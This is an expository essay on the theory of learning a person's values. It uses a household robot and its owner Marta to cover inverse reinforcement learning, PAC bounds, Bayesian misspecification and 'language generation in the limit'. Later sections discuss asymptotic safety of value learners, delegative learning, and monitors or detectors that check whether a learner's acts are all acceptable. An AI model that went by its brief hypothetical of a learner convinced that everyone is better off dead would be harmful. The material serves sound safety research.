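The argument works for any finite number of states and actions. It requires one observed choice in each state, so a robot that knows the number of states knows when it has seen enough. The assumptions exclude the zero function because they don't allow every action to be equally good.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The robot knows every place and where each move leads | It may credit Marta with wanting a result that her move does not bring about |
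| The robot knows how she discounts the future | It may infer rewards under which she should have acted differently |
| Marta always takes the best action | It may mistake a wrong turning for a preference |
| Each place has only one best action | It may take a habit for a strict preference |
| The robot sees a choice in every place | It may wait forever |
| Her rewards stay the same | Its answer may be out of date |

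Suppose she discounts each hour by 0.7 but the robot assumes 0.9. The robot may then infer the homely function, which fits her walk at 0.9. At 0.7, however, the homely function makes staying at home the best plan, because the lake is too far in the future to be worth an hour in the café. The robot is then certain of a reward function that, at her actual discount, contradicts the walk it was inferred from.

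The assumption of perfect choice is just as fragile. Skalse and Abate prove that if Marta's behaviour depends on her rewards in any way other than perfect choice, the best plans under the inferred function may not be the best under her actual rewards. The usual model of noisy choice still gives the right best plans for anyone who takes the best action most often, but under that model three choices no longer prove anything.

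Ties cause a subtler problem. If being at home were worth 9, the café 0 and the lake 10, Marta would be indifferent between staying at home and setting out. She might still set out every time, and her record would look the same as if she had a strict preference. If we also assume that she eventually takes every action that is tied for best, the robot can identify the class in the limit by guessing that the best actions are those it has seen so far. But as long as she has taken only one of the two actions in some place, she may still take the other, so the robot becomes certain only if she turns out to be indifferent everywhere.

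If Marta starts her day at the lake, she stays there, so the robot never sees what she would do at home or in the café. It will never get evidence against its guess, but it can tell that it has not finished, because it has seen only one of the three choices it needs. Someone could drive her home to see what she does there, but that would be intervening rather than just observing.

Even when every assumption holds, the robot can identify only the class of functions. That is enough to plan Marta's day while the path stays open, but the class includes both the outdoor and the homely functions, so the robot can't tell which of them describes her values.

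### New tasks and surprises

To learn more than the class, the robot has to see Marta deal with different tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits her reward function into two parts. One part, *θ*, is her own and stays the same in every task. It includes her concern for things like her health, her finances and her moral principles. The other part, *R*, is set by the task, and the robot knows what it is. In each task she acts optimally for *θ + R*. When she parks a car, for instance, *R* rewards getting into the space, and *θ* accounts for her reluctance to box in the neighbours.

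Two candidates, *θ* and *θ′*, lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same amount in every state. If a task's reward is −*θ′*, a person with *θ′* finds every state worth zero and is indifferent between all actions. A person with *θ* is equally indifferent only if *θ − θ′* is the same in every state. Otherwise she prefers some state to another, and her behaviour will show this in a task where she can move from the worse to the better. Doubling *θ* can now change behaviour, because the task's rewards provide a fixed scale.

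If the robot may choose the tasks, it can measure *θ* to any desired accuracy. Suppose home is worth 0 to Marta and every other place is worth between −1 and 1. In each task, she can stay where she is for good or go home for good, and the robot sets an hourly charge or payment for staying. If she stays at the lake free of charge, the lake is worth at least 0 to her. If she also stays at a charge of 0.5, it is worth at least 0.5, and the robot tries 0.75 next. Ten tasks determine the value to within 0.001. The same ten tasks can measure every place, because each task can set a separate charge for each place and show what she does there. The robot can calculate beforehand how many tasks it needs, so here too it knows when it has finished, to the chosen accuracy.

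Usually, however, life sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues then let the robot propose a plan for each new task. If the plan falls short of the best by more than some tolerance *ε*, Marta is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for *θ*, and always plans as if the centre were correct. After a surprise, her demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the robot draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, while a small neighbourhood of the true *θ* always survives. So the number of surprises can never exceed

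*2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),*

where *d* is the number of unknown values. With home fixed at 0, Marta's café and lake make *d* = 2, and for a tolerance of 0.1 the limit is 48. With ten unknown values it is 1,064. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid surprises altogether: in the worst case, the expected number grows at least in proportion to *d* log(1/*ε*).

The limit on surprises holds for any sequence of tasks, but it doesn't determine when the last surprise will come. If Marta's life brings the same shopping trip every day for ten years, the robot can copy her first demonstration and not surprise her again in that time. But it learns nothing more about *θ*, so an unfamiliar task in the eleventh year may lead it to surprise her. As with a limit on changes of mind, counting helps only if the robot reaches the limit. Short of that, Amin and colleagues show that the robot's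 estimate must be within *ε* of the truth once no possible task could lead it to surprise her, but a robot that can't choose its tasks can't bring this about.

The method also depends on Marta noticing when a plan is poor. Amin and colleagues argue that if she doesn't notice, the plan arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems fair for a bad parking manoeuvre, but it is less convincing if the robot has signed her up for an insurance policy and she learns what it excludes only when she makes a claim after a fire.

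Armstrong and Mindermann found that no variety of situations can reveal what a person wants. Repeated IRL appears to contradict this because Amin and colleagues assume that Marta plans optimally and wants the task's reward as well as her own. If she walks away from the lake when the robot charges her enough, it concludes that the lake is worth less to her than the money. Without the assumption that she plans optimally, the robot couldn't rule out that she hates money and always chooses the worst plan, because she would then walk away at the same price.

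## What high probability says about convergence

Few people demand certainty before acting on what they know about someone else. Marta's manufacturer might be satisfied if its robots were right about 999,999 customers in a million, despite a proof that no robot can be certain. The strongest reply to the results about learners that cannot tell when they have converged is that high probability may be enough, and statisticians have made this reply precise in several ways.

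Suppose the designers assume that every act Marta forbids has at least a 1 per cent chance of coming up in her reports on any given day, independently of other days. Each forbidden act then has at most a 1 in 8,400 chance of going unmentioned for 899 days. The manufacturer can now set a deadline, but only because of an assumption about the evidence, as with Marta's promise to name everything within a month. If selling the piano instead comes up once in ten years on average, it has a 78 per cent chance of going unmentioned for 899 days.

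### Probably approximately correct

A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, its answer lies within *ε* of the right one. The designers choose both numbers and can use the theory to work out how much data is enough. In the best-known version, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, *ε* limits how often the learner is wrong about cases that arise in the same way as its data. This standard is sensible for a spam filter. But a robot that misjudges one request in 10,000 counts as very accurate even if that request is to sell the piano, because the standard ignores how serious each error is.

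Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter standard. Their learner estimates the whole feasible set, and the guarantee is

*P(distance between the true and estimated feasible sets ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.*

The distance is at most *ε* if every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by no more than *ε* for any state, action or step. A difference therefore counts as much in a rare situation as in a common one.

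In each round, the algorithm tries every action in every state, updates its estimates of where the actions lead, and computes a margin of error for each. It stops when every margin is below *ε*. The learner can therefore tell when it has finished, to the chosen accuracy and confidence. But it must be able to place itself in any state any number of times, and the person it learns from must always act optimally. It also learns only which reward functions fit her behaviour, so even a perfect result would not rule out either the outdoor or the homely function.

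For *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, in a world whose rules stay the same from step to step, the number of samples needed in the worst case is of order

*(H²SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S).*

Raising confidence takes relatively few extra samples, since cutting the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles log(1/*δ*). Ten times the accuracy, however, takes a hundred times as many samples. The formula also omits large constants. With ten states, two actions, 12 steps, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 1/32, the lower bound is about 2,100 samples, while the algorithm would take hundreds of millions.

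Metelli and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if designers shrink the feasible set by assuming that Marta's rewards depend only on where she is. Suppose she takes the river road, which the robot estimates is very slightly more likely than the alternative to lead her past a certain neighbour. The robot infers that she doesn't mind meeting him. If the river road is in fact slightly less likely to lead her past him, the robot should have inferred the opposite. An error in the estimated chances, however small, can therefore cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

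### Thirty choices

A smaller example shows how confidence grows. Each afternoon the robot offers Marta tea or coffee. It considers two reward functions, one in which tea is worth one unit more to her than coffee and one in which the reverse is true. In the usual model of noisy choice, she picks tea with probability 0.731 under the first and 0.269 under the second.

The robot starts with even odds. After each choice, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two reward functions gave to that choice. The ratio is 0.731/0.269 for tea, which equals *e*, and 1/*e* for coffee. In logarithms, each tea adds 1 and each coffee subtracts 1, so

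*log-odds for the tea function = number of teas − number of coffees.*

If Marta does prefer tea, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 per choice. Reaching odds of a million to one, or log-odds of 13.8, takes about 30 choices.

In this example the robot is a Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior. A prior is consistent if, whichever hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates on it with probability one. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) reviews results by David Freedman on when this happens for independent observations with fixed chances. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges on the true chances exactly when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a learner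 whose prior meets this condition may still grow ever more confident of a false hypothesis.

Consistency, like identification in the limit, gives no time by which the robot's inferences will have converged. The robot therefore has reason to check its odds after every choice and stop when they are high enough, but repeated checking invalidates many ordinary statistics. A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the truth with probability 0.95 at a sample size fixed in advance. If the robot recomputes the interval after every choice, forever, it will eventually get one that excludes the truth. A 95 per cent confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for each sample size such that, with probability at least 0.95, all of the intervals contain the truth.

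Confidence sequences rely on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose Marta prefers tea, and consider the odds against the tea function. They start at 1, and each choice multiplies them by 1/*e* or *e*. On average, the multiplier is

*0.731 × (1/e) + 0.269 × e = 1.*

Ville's inequality implies that a positive quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value. So if the robot announces its answer as soon as the odds reach a million to one in either direction, it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of announcing the wrong reward function, however often it checks the odds.

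The robot can use the same method if Marta's probability of picking tea, *p*, might be anything from 0 to 1. For each value of *p*, it computes how probable the record would be, and it discards the value once the average of these probabilities over all values of *p* is 20 times higher. The chance that it ever discards the true value is at most 1 in 20. If she picks tea 50 times in 100, the remaining values run from about 0.35 to 0.65. After 5,000 teas in 10,000 choices, they run from 0.481 to 0.519, which is about twice as wide as an ordinary interval. This guarantee also depends on *p* staying the same and on one day's choice having no effect on the next.

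### What current methods need

Usually nobody can place Marta in every possible state, so the learner has to use whatever trajectories she produces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of known features and that different sets of weights always predict different behaviour. It proves that, with high probability, the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* trajectories. A hundred times as many trajectories therefore reduce the error itself to a tenth. When actions have predictable results and the model of her choices is right, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

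Their measure of error gives little weight to differences that hardly affect behaviour. Estimates of the simulated Shanghai drivers' weights for fuel and travel time could therefore look accurate by this measure while still being some way from the true values. The bound also applies only above a certain sample size, which depends on how sharply the data separate the best weights from nearby ones. Designers may not know this size beforehand, in which case the bound gives them a rate of learning but no stopping time.

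Allowing for a person's mistakes can greatly increase the number of queries needed. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers a person who falls short of the best plan by an amount within known limits. It proves that learning the feasible set can then take at least as many queries about her behaviour as there are states, even if she always does the same thing in the same state and the problem has a simple linear structure. A robot that distinguishes a million states of a kitchen could therefore need at least a million answers.

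Learning from comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the same formula for noisy choice to any pair of options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when people follow the model exactly, the scoring function that best predicts their answers is the true reward function. How quickly a learner finds the right ranking depends on two quantities, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits to Pukdee and colleagues: the margin, or how much better one option is than another, and how well the comparisons connect the options. The robot could see a million comparisons between films and a million between restaurants without learning whether Marta would rather see a film or eat out.

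The answers may also carry very little information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of labels any procedure needs, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose Marta thinks about the robot's question only one time in a hundred and otherwise answers at random. If she prefers tea, she now picks it with probability 0.5023, and the robot needs about 320,000 choices, instead of 30, to reach million-to-one odds. This assumes the robot knows how rarely she thinks. If it doesn't, her answers look just like those of an attentive person who slightly prefers tea.

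### A person neither hypothesis allows

Now suppose that Marta doesn't care whether she gets tea or coffee. Both of the robot's reward functions are then wrong. This is a case of misspecification, which means that the truth lies outside the hypothesis class or the assumed link between values and behaviour is wrong.

The log-odds now rise or fall by 1 with equal probability, so they follow a symmetric random walk. Their average is zero, but their typical distance from zero after *n* choices is √*n*, which is 100 after 10,000 choices. By then the robot has about a 90 per cent chance of favouring one reward function over the other by more than a million to one. With probability one, the reward function it favours also changes infinitely often.

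The reversals can be far apart. For any large *n*, there is about an even chance that the log-odds never return to zero between choice *n* and choice 2*n*. A tester could easily see the robot favour the same reward function at enormous odds from choice 5,000 to choice 10,000, and conclude that it had converged. Ville's inequality does not bound the chance of this error, because it assumes that one of the two reward functions is right. A robot that announces its answer once the odds reach a million to one will do so after about 200 choices on average, and the answer is certain to be wrong.

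In this case the designers can easily find the fault by comparing the two reward functions with the record, since the odds only compare them with each other. If Marta has picked tea 50 times in 100, when one function predicts about 73 and the other about 27, neither fits. The confidence sequence for *p* has already excluded both. If the designers had included indifference as a third hypothesis, the odds in its favour against either rival would have reached a million to one after about 115 choices on average.

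An exact tie between two wrong hypotheses is a special case. Suppose Marta picks tea 52 per cent of the time. The log-odds then drift upwards by 0.04 per choice and reach about 400 after 10,000 choices. The robot's opinion eventually stabilises, and it is almost certain that tea is worth one unit more to her, when the true difference is 0.08.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this problem in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that may have more than one member, and it need not settle down within that set. The set contains the hypotheses closest to the truth, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, also found for much larger models. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* gives the true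 probabilities and *Q* the hypothesis's, it is

*D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),*

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. For an indifferent Marta, both reward functions have a divergence of 0.12, so neither wins. If she picks tea 52 per cent of the time, the divergences are 0.10 and 0.14, and the tea function wins.

Recent bounds for reward learning contain the same distinction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results still hold when no reward function in the class produces the person's behaviour. In that case, the weights approach the best-fitting ones, but a gap between predicted and actual behaviour remains however many trajectories she provides. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly finds that error in the inferred reward comes both from having finitely many comparisons and from having a wrong model of how the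 world works. More comparisons reduce the second kind of error only if they also improve the model.

The small probability *δ* in a guarantee covers only the risk of unrepresentative data. If the designers think there is a 5 per cent chance that their model of Marta's choices is wrong, reducing *δ* from one in a thousand to one in a million should barely change how much they trust the result.

A model that is correct for each person can be wrong for the group. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a result that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to people with different preferences ranks options by the Borda rule, even with infinitely many samples. This rule scores an option by how often it beats the others, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Suppose 70 per cent of a town's residents prefer a new car park to a park by one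 unit, and 30 per cent prefer the park by five. On average, the park is better by 0.8 units. But the residents' pooled answers favour the car park 51 per cent of the time, so the learner ranks it first and becomes more confident as answers accumulate.

Misspecification can also change how much data a learner needs. According to the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the number of random comparisons needed grows like *n* log *n* for *n* options. With any departure from the model, it eventually grows like *n*². For 500 options, the boundary between the two growth rates is an error of about 0.000016 in the predicted probabilities, and the error in the thesis's own example is about 0.08.

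The harm done by a wrong model of people is partly an empirical question, and Skalse and Abate review several studies of it. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present, while most IRL assumes a fixed discount factor. They are also often risk-sensitive, which most methods ignore. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested a range of models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a better one reduced them. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a learner that is wrong about which options a person had can fail catastrophically. For example, if Marta takes the bus because her car is at the garage, a robot that thinks the car is outside will conclude that she likes buses. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data instead, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

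A learner that acts on its guesses also affects the evidence it gets. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyse Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the current posterior and acts as if it were true. Their example is a firm with two wrong models of demand, one implying that a high price is best and the other that a low price is best. If sales at each price support the model used to choose it, chance determines which price the firm eventually settles on, and it may be the worse one. If sales at each price count against the model used to choose it, the firm switches between the prices forever, although demand never changes. If one model fits better at both prices, the firm settles on that model.

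A robot that learns from Marta's reactions to its own suggestions is in a similar position, even if, unlike the system in Bob's case, it never changes what she wants. Dai and colleagues expect endless switching among all the hypotheses to become rarer as the number of hypotheses grows, which would make a false appearance of convergence more common.

### Certain in advance of success

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953 implies that, for any hypothesis whose truth the complete evidence would settle, a Bayesian learner gives probability one to eventually becoming certain of the truth about it. Gong, Kadane and colleagues explain in *Deceptive Credences* (2021) that the theorem assumes countable additivity. Under countable additivity, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

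Belot calls this self-assurance "orgulity", an old word for pride, and argues that it is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality because learners must be sure of success even at tasks where failure is, in one sense, the normal result. One such task is to decide whether Marta forbids only finitely many acts, given her labels for acts 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every finite sequence of labels is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever labels have arrived so far, some further labels would put the learner's probability for "finitely many" at a half or more and others would put it below a half.

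Failure is normal in a topological sense that a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding labels to a record, as many as they like each time, and continue forever. A set of records is meagre, and counts as small, if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished record out of it. A property is typical if the records that lack it form a meagre set. On each turn, the second player can add labels that raise an open-minded robot's probability above a half, and then labels that lower it below a half. The robot then never stops changing its opinion, whatever the first player does. Failure is therefore typical for every open-minded prior, even though each such prior gives it probability zero.

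The same game gives a reason to doubt that typical failures matter. When the players build a record of coin tosses, the second player can, on each turn, add enough heads to bring their share above 99 per cent and then enough tails to bring it below 1 per cent. The share of heads therefore never settles in a typical record, but "typical" in this sense doesn't mean likely, because a fair coin has no chance of producing such a record.

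Belot's complaint does not depend entirely on typicality. Any method for this task fails on some records. A sensible person might admit a small chance of meeting a record on which their method fails, but a Bayesian with countably additive probabilities must give this probability zero. Belot rejects the reply that these failures are mere sceptical fantasies, because in this task the evidence eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the complete record. A rule against open-minded priors would not help either, because it would require the robot to settle irrevocably on an answer after finitely many labels, when nothing in the labels justifies that.

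Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians can be as humble as they like if they give up countable additivity. Gong and colleagues answer that this humility can have no practical effect. In Elga's example, the learner becomes certain about the hypothesis whatever it observes, and being certain of a falsehood feels the same to it as being certain of the truth. Its earlier admission that it might be deceived therefore makes no difference to any later decision. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend a stronger version of Belot's argument and say that Cisewski and colleagues, in a recent rejoinder, attribute to him conditions he doesn't endorse.

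The tea and coffee example illustrates a related point without topology. The robot with two reward functions gave probability zero to a record in which the share of teas settles at one half, and probability one to finding the truth. But Marta was indifferent, so the robot received just such a record, and its opinion swung back and forth forever. The robot's confidence that it would succeed came from its prior, so that confidence was not evidence that the prior was good.

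### Safety in the limit and before it

The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asks whether a value learner could be safe for its whole lifetime with probability one. Its author had already argued, under certain assumptions, for a weaker result, that a particular agent would become "benign" in the long run with probability one. Even if the hardest part were solved, and the agent correctly understood what counts as evidence about the values that humanity endorses on reflection, some sequence of observations would presumably still convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive chance that they would write exactly that sequence, and the probability of lifetime safety is therefore below one. This argument doesn't rule out long-run safety with probability one, because the proportion of flipped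 bits settles at a very low level and a competent learner should be able to allow for it.

The author was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and the argument would also apply to a lift or a pacemaker. It rules out a guarantee with probability one but not one with probability 0.999999. One commenter therefore objected to the title, because the post shows only that the existing concrete results for value learning were all asymptotic. Given the post's generous assumption about evidence, the commenter expected a PAC-type bound to be possible, under which the agent would probably be close to optimal by some stated time. Such a bound would probably require restricting the agent to Markov decision processes, because nothing stronger than asymptotic optimality seemed likely in general environments.

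Another commenter pointed to an existing result of this kind, for delegative reinforcement learning. On each round, the agent acts only if it is confident enough that its adviser might have done the same thing, and otherwise lets the adviser act. The proof assumes a finite Markov decision process, an adviser who never makes an irrecoverable mistake, and at least a small chance that the adviser takes the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent's regret is bounded, including its losses during learning, and its results approach the best possible as it gives more weight to the distant future. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses. A later version allows the adviser a small probability of disaster.

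The participants then discussed whether real environments allow the kind of recovery that such bounds require. One thought that this recovery is usually impossible. The commenter who had described the delegative result replied that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption should hold approximately. That is plausible for choosing between tea and coffee, but when the action is selling the piano, the guarantee depends on an adviser who already knows not to do it.

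## Producing acceptable actions without identifying the values

Marta only needs her robot to do things she finds acceptable, and it might do this without ever working out what her values are. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that a learner with this more modest aim can succeed in many cases where identification is impossible. They had language models in mind, which produce new sentences without being given a complete grammar.

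### From naming to acting

In their game, as in mistake-bounded generation, the learner produces new strings without having to name the language. A text presents every string of the true language, which comes from a countable list of candidates. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, every string it produces belongs to the true language and has not yet appeared in the text. It gets no feedback on its strings. Every candidate must be infinite, or the learner could run out of new strings.

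Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm can learn to generate new strings from the target language for every countable list of candidate languages, provided it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. But no algorithm can always identify the target from positive examples alone, even when the candidates are just the regular languages.

In Marta's case, the strings of the language are the acts she finds acceptable, and her demonstrations are the text. Suppose she forbids some finite set of acts and eventually performs every other act. No learner can identify her rule from demonstrations, as we saw earlier, but the robot can propose the act numbered one higher than the highest she has performed. Once she has performed an act numbered above everything she forbids, every act it proposes from then on is acceptable.

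This reading assumes that each act is either acceptable or not, whatever the circumstances, and that the designers' list includes Marta's set of acceptable acts. It also assumes that she never demonstrates an act she would object to and eventually demonstrates every act she accepts. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes the last condition by letting the examples cover only part of the target set. The robot must also need new acts, since otherwise it could copy her first one forever. The theorem allows early mistakes, so a robot that sells the piano on day 3 still succeeds if all its acts from day 4 onward are acceptable.

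### Working inside smaller candidates

If the robot simply worked down the list, it could get stuck on a candidate that is too large, as can happen in identification from a text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore gives priority to smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. The algorithm proposes the first new act from the last critical candidate.

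Suppose the list contains five candidates, in this order: all positive numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 4, and the multiples of 8. Marta accepts the multiples of 4.

| Marta's act | Critical candidates | Robot's proposal | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | All numbers, evens | 2, from the evens | No |
| 8 | All numbers, evens, multiples of 4 and of 8 | 16, from the multiples of 8 | Yes |
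| 4 | All numbers, evens, multiples of 4 | 12, from the multiples of 4 | Yes |

On the second day the robot uses the wrong candidate, but its proposal is acceptable because that candidate is a subset of the true one.

The general proof uses the same idea. A candidate listed before the true one may lack some act that Marta accepts, and it is eliminated once she performs that act. After finitely many eliminations, every earlier candidate that remains contains the true set, so the true set is critical from then on. Any critical candidate later in the list must be a subset of the true set, so the last critical candidate is either the true set or a subset of it. If the list is infinite, the robot considers one more candidate each day and eventually reaches the true one.

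The robot never learns which critical candidate is the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that, when the list is infinite, the algorithm "can not be sure when it has reached this point".

### Where a deadline returns

If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many acts in common. Let *m* be the largest number that any such group shares. Once Marta has performed *m* + 1 different acts, the candidates that still fit share at least *m* + 1 acts, so they must share infinitely many. The robot can safely propose any of these shared acts.

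For example, suppose there are only two possible customers. One accepts every indoor act and ten outdoor ones, and the other accepts every outdoor act and ten indoor ones. Both accept 20 of the same acts, so 21 different demonstrations are enough. In the example with multiples, all five candidates include the multiples of 24, so the robot needs no demonstrations and could have proposed 48 on the first day.

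Generation is *uniform* if, as here, one number of different examples is enough for every target in the class. It is *non-uniform* if that number may depend on the target but not on the order of the examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use this distinction to ask how soon a generator can succeed. Every countable list allows non-uniform generation, because a learner can apply the finite argument to more of the list, starting from the beginning, as it sees more different examples. But the number that is enough for Marta then depends on her set's position on the list, which the robot doesn't know.

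When customers can forbid any finite set of acts, no fixed number of demonstrations guarantees that the robot's later proposals will be acceptable to every customer. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) uses this class to show that success in the limit may guarantee nothing about any finite period. Whatever method the robot uses, some customer forbids all of its first thousand proposals while demonstrating other acts.

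Even for a finite list, the deadline may be of little use. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a later paper with the same main title, prove that although a sufficient number of examples exists for every pair of infinite languages given by context-free grammars, no algorithm can compute one for every pair. From any program, they construct two grammars whose languages share 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after *t* steps. An algorithm that computed a sufficient number would therefore put an upper limit on how long the program could run before halting, which would solve the halting problem.

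For simpler languages, a program can compute how many examples are enough, but the number may be enormous. Arenas and colleagues construct families of four regular languages, each recognised by a fairly small automaton, that need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ examples.

Another of their constructions is easy to restate in terms of housework. Suppose a routine is a sequence of chores numbered 1 to 20. One candidate accepts a routine if it includes every even-numbered chore at least once and no odd-numbered chore more than once. The other swaps odd and even. Both accept any routine that includes each chore exactly once, and there are about 2.4 quintillion of these. Even if Marta demonstrated all of them, the robot would have no evidence about which candidate was right.

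In the meantime, though, the robot could safely propose shared routines she had not yet demonstrated. It would make at most one mistake, when those routines ran out, as in the earlier example of mistake-bounded generation.

This approach is less helpful if Marta makes requests. A household robot mostly gets requests, and it can't answer one about the garden by tidying the kitchen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study prompts, where the learner has to complete a string that someone else has begun. Suppose two candidates agree about the kitchen and disagree about the garden. If Marta demonstrates only kitchen acts, however many, and then asks for help in the garden, the robot can only guess. So even with two candidates, no fixed number of examples is enough. Success in the limit is still possible for every countable list of candidates if each candidate allows infinitely many responses to every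 request.

### Knowing that the proposals are acceptable

A robot can sometimes be certain that its acts are acceptable without being certain of Marta's values. Suppose the acts she accepts form an arithmetic progression that runs either upwards from some number or endlessly in both directions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no learner can identify such a set from a text. But once Marta has performed acts 5 and 8, the robot knows that 11, 14, 17 and so on are acceptable, even though it may never know whether the progression has a lowest member.

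*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) describes certifiable generation, in which the learner chooses an infinite set to act from and may certify it only if it lies inside every candidate that fits the examples. For every target and every order of examples, the learner must eventually issue a certificate. In stable generation, the chosen set must eventually be valid and stop changing, but the learner need not know that this has happened. Uniform generation implies certifiable generation, which implies stable generation, which implies generation in the limit. None of these implications holds in reverse.

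Even stable generation is impossible when customers can forbid any finite set of acts. Suppose a robot always settled on an infinite set of acts when a customer forbade nothing. Some finite record of demonstrations would then lock it onto a set *G*, whatever acts followed. Another customer could begin with the same record but forbid an act in *G* that isn't in the record. The robot would keep *G* forever, even though it includes a forbidden act.

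A robot that succeeds with all these customers must therefore keep changing its set forever for some orders of demonstrations. This can happen with a customer who forbids nothing, so that every act the robot proposes is acceptable. A monitor that waited for the set to stop changing would never approve the robot.

Someone could instead check the robot's range of acts from outside, using a detector like the one Karbasi and colleagues study. Detection from valid examples alone is as hard as identification, and their proof turns any such detector into a learner. The learner runs the detector on each candidate that fits the examples, as if that candidate were the robot's whole range of acts. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that includes an unacceptable act, and the examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks an acceptable one. The first candidate on the list to pass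 both tests is eventually the true one. So a robot can learn to act acceptably for any countable list, but for many lists no detector can learn to tell whether a robot's acts are all acceptable.

Labels for all the unacceptable acts remove this obstacle, because the detector can raise an alarm as soon as one of these acts turns out to be in the robot's range, and it never has to withdraw that alarm. If the robot's range contains nothing unacceptable, the detector is right from the start, but in general it can't confirm this, because the next label might expose an unacceptable act in the range. A detector that relies only on examples of acceptable acts may also have to withdraw an alarm, because it can raise one after guessing the target wrongly.

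### Adding prohibitions

Marta might also give the robot examples of what she forbids. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a learner that receives two texts, one from a target set *K* and one from a harmful set *H*, with each string labelled by its source. The two sets may overlap. The learner must eventually produce only new strings from *K* ∖ *H*, the part of *K* outside *H*. If that part is finite, the learner must instead reach a point after which it always reports that nothing safe is left. For Marta, *K* could be the useful acts and *H* the acts she forbids.

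Two texts together still provide less information than an informant. The learner never receives a report that an act is safe, so an act that Marta has so far only called useful may later be reported as forbidden.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first prove that no learner can always identify the safe set. In their example, every integer is useful. The harmful integers are 0, 2, 4 and so on, together with either the negative numbers down to some −*a* or all the negative numbers. An adversary reports every integer as useful and the non-negative even ones as harmful, until the learner guesses that all the negative numbers are safe. The adversary then reports −1 as harmful, waits for the learner to guess that everything below −1 is safe, reports −2 as harmful, and continues this way. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the adversary reports no more negative numbers as harmful, and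 the learner never identifies the safe set. Otherwise, every negative number is harmful, and the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

Their next theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. The proof uses a safe generator to compare two candidates, presenting one as the target and the other as harmful. If the generator finds nothing safe, the first candidate lies inside the second. A learner could use these comparisons to sort the candidates that fit its examples, putting smaller ones before larger ones, and guess the first. However, the proof assumes that by some stage all the wrong candidates ahead of the true one have been ruled out. If the list is infinite, there may be no such stage, because new, smaller candidates can keep appearing.

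Other papers in this young field have similar gaps. Li and Zhang (2026) translated much of the field's literature into a computer-checkable form in *GenLimitLib*. Of 405 claims from 30 papers, they list 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and another five as having incomplete proofs or underspecified statements.

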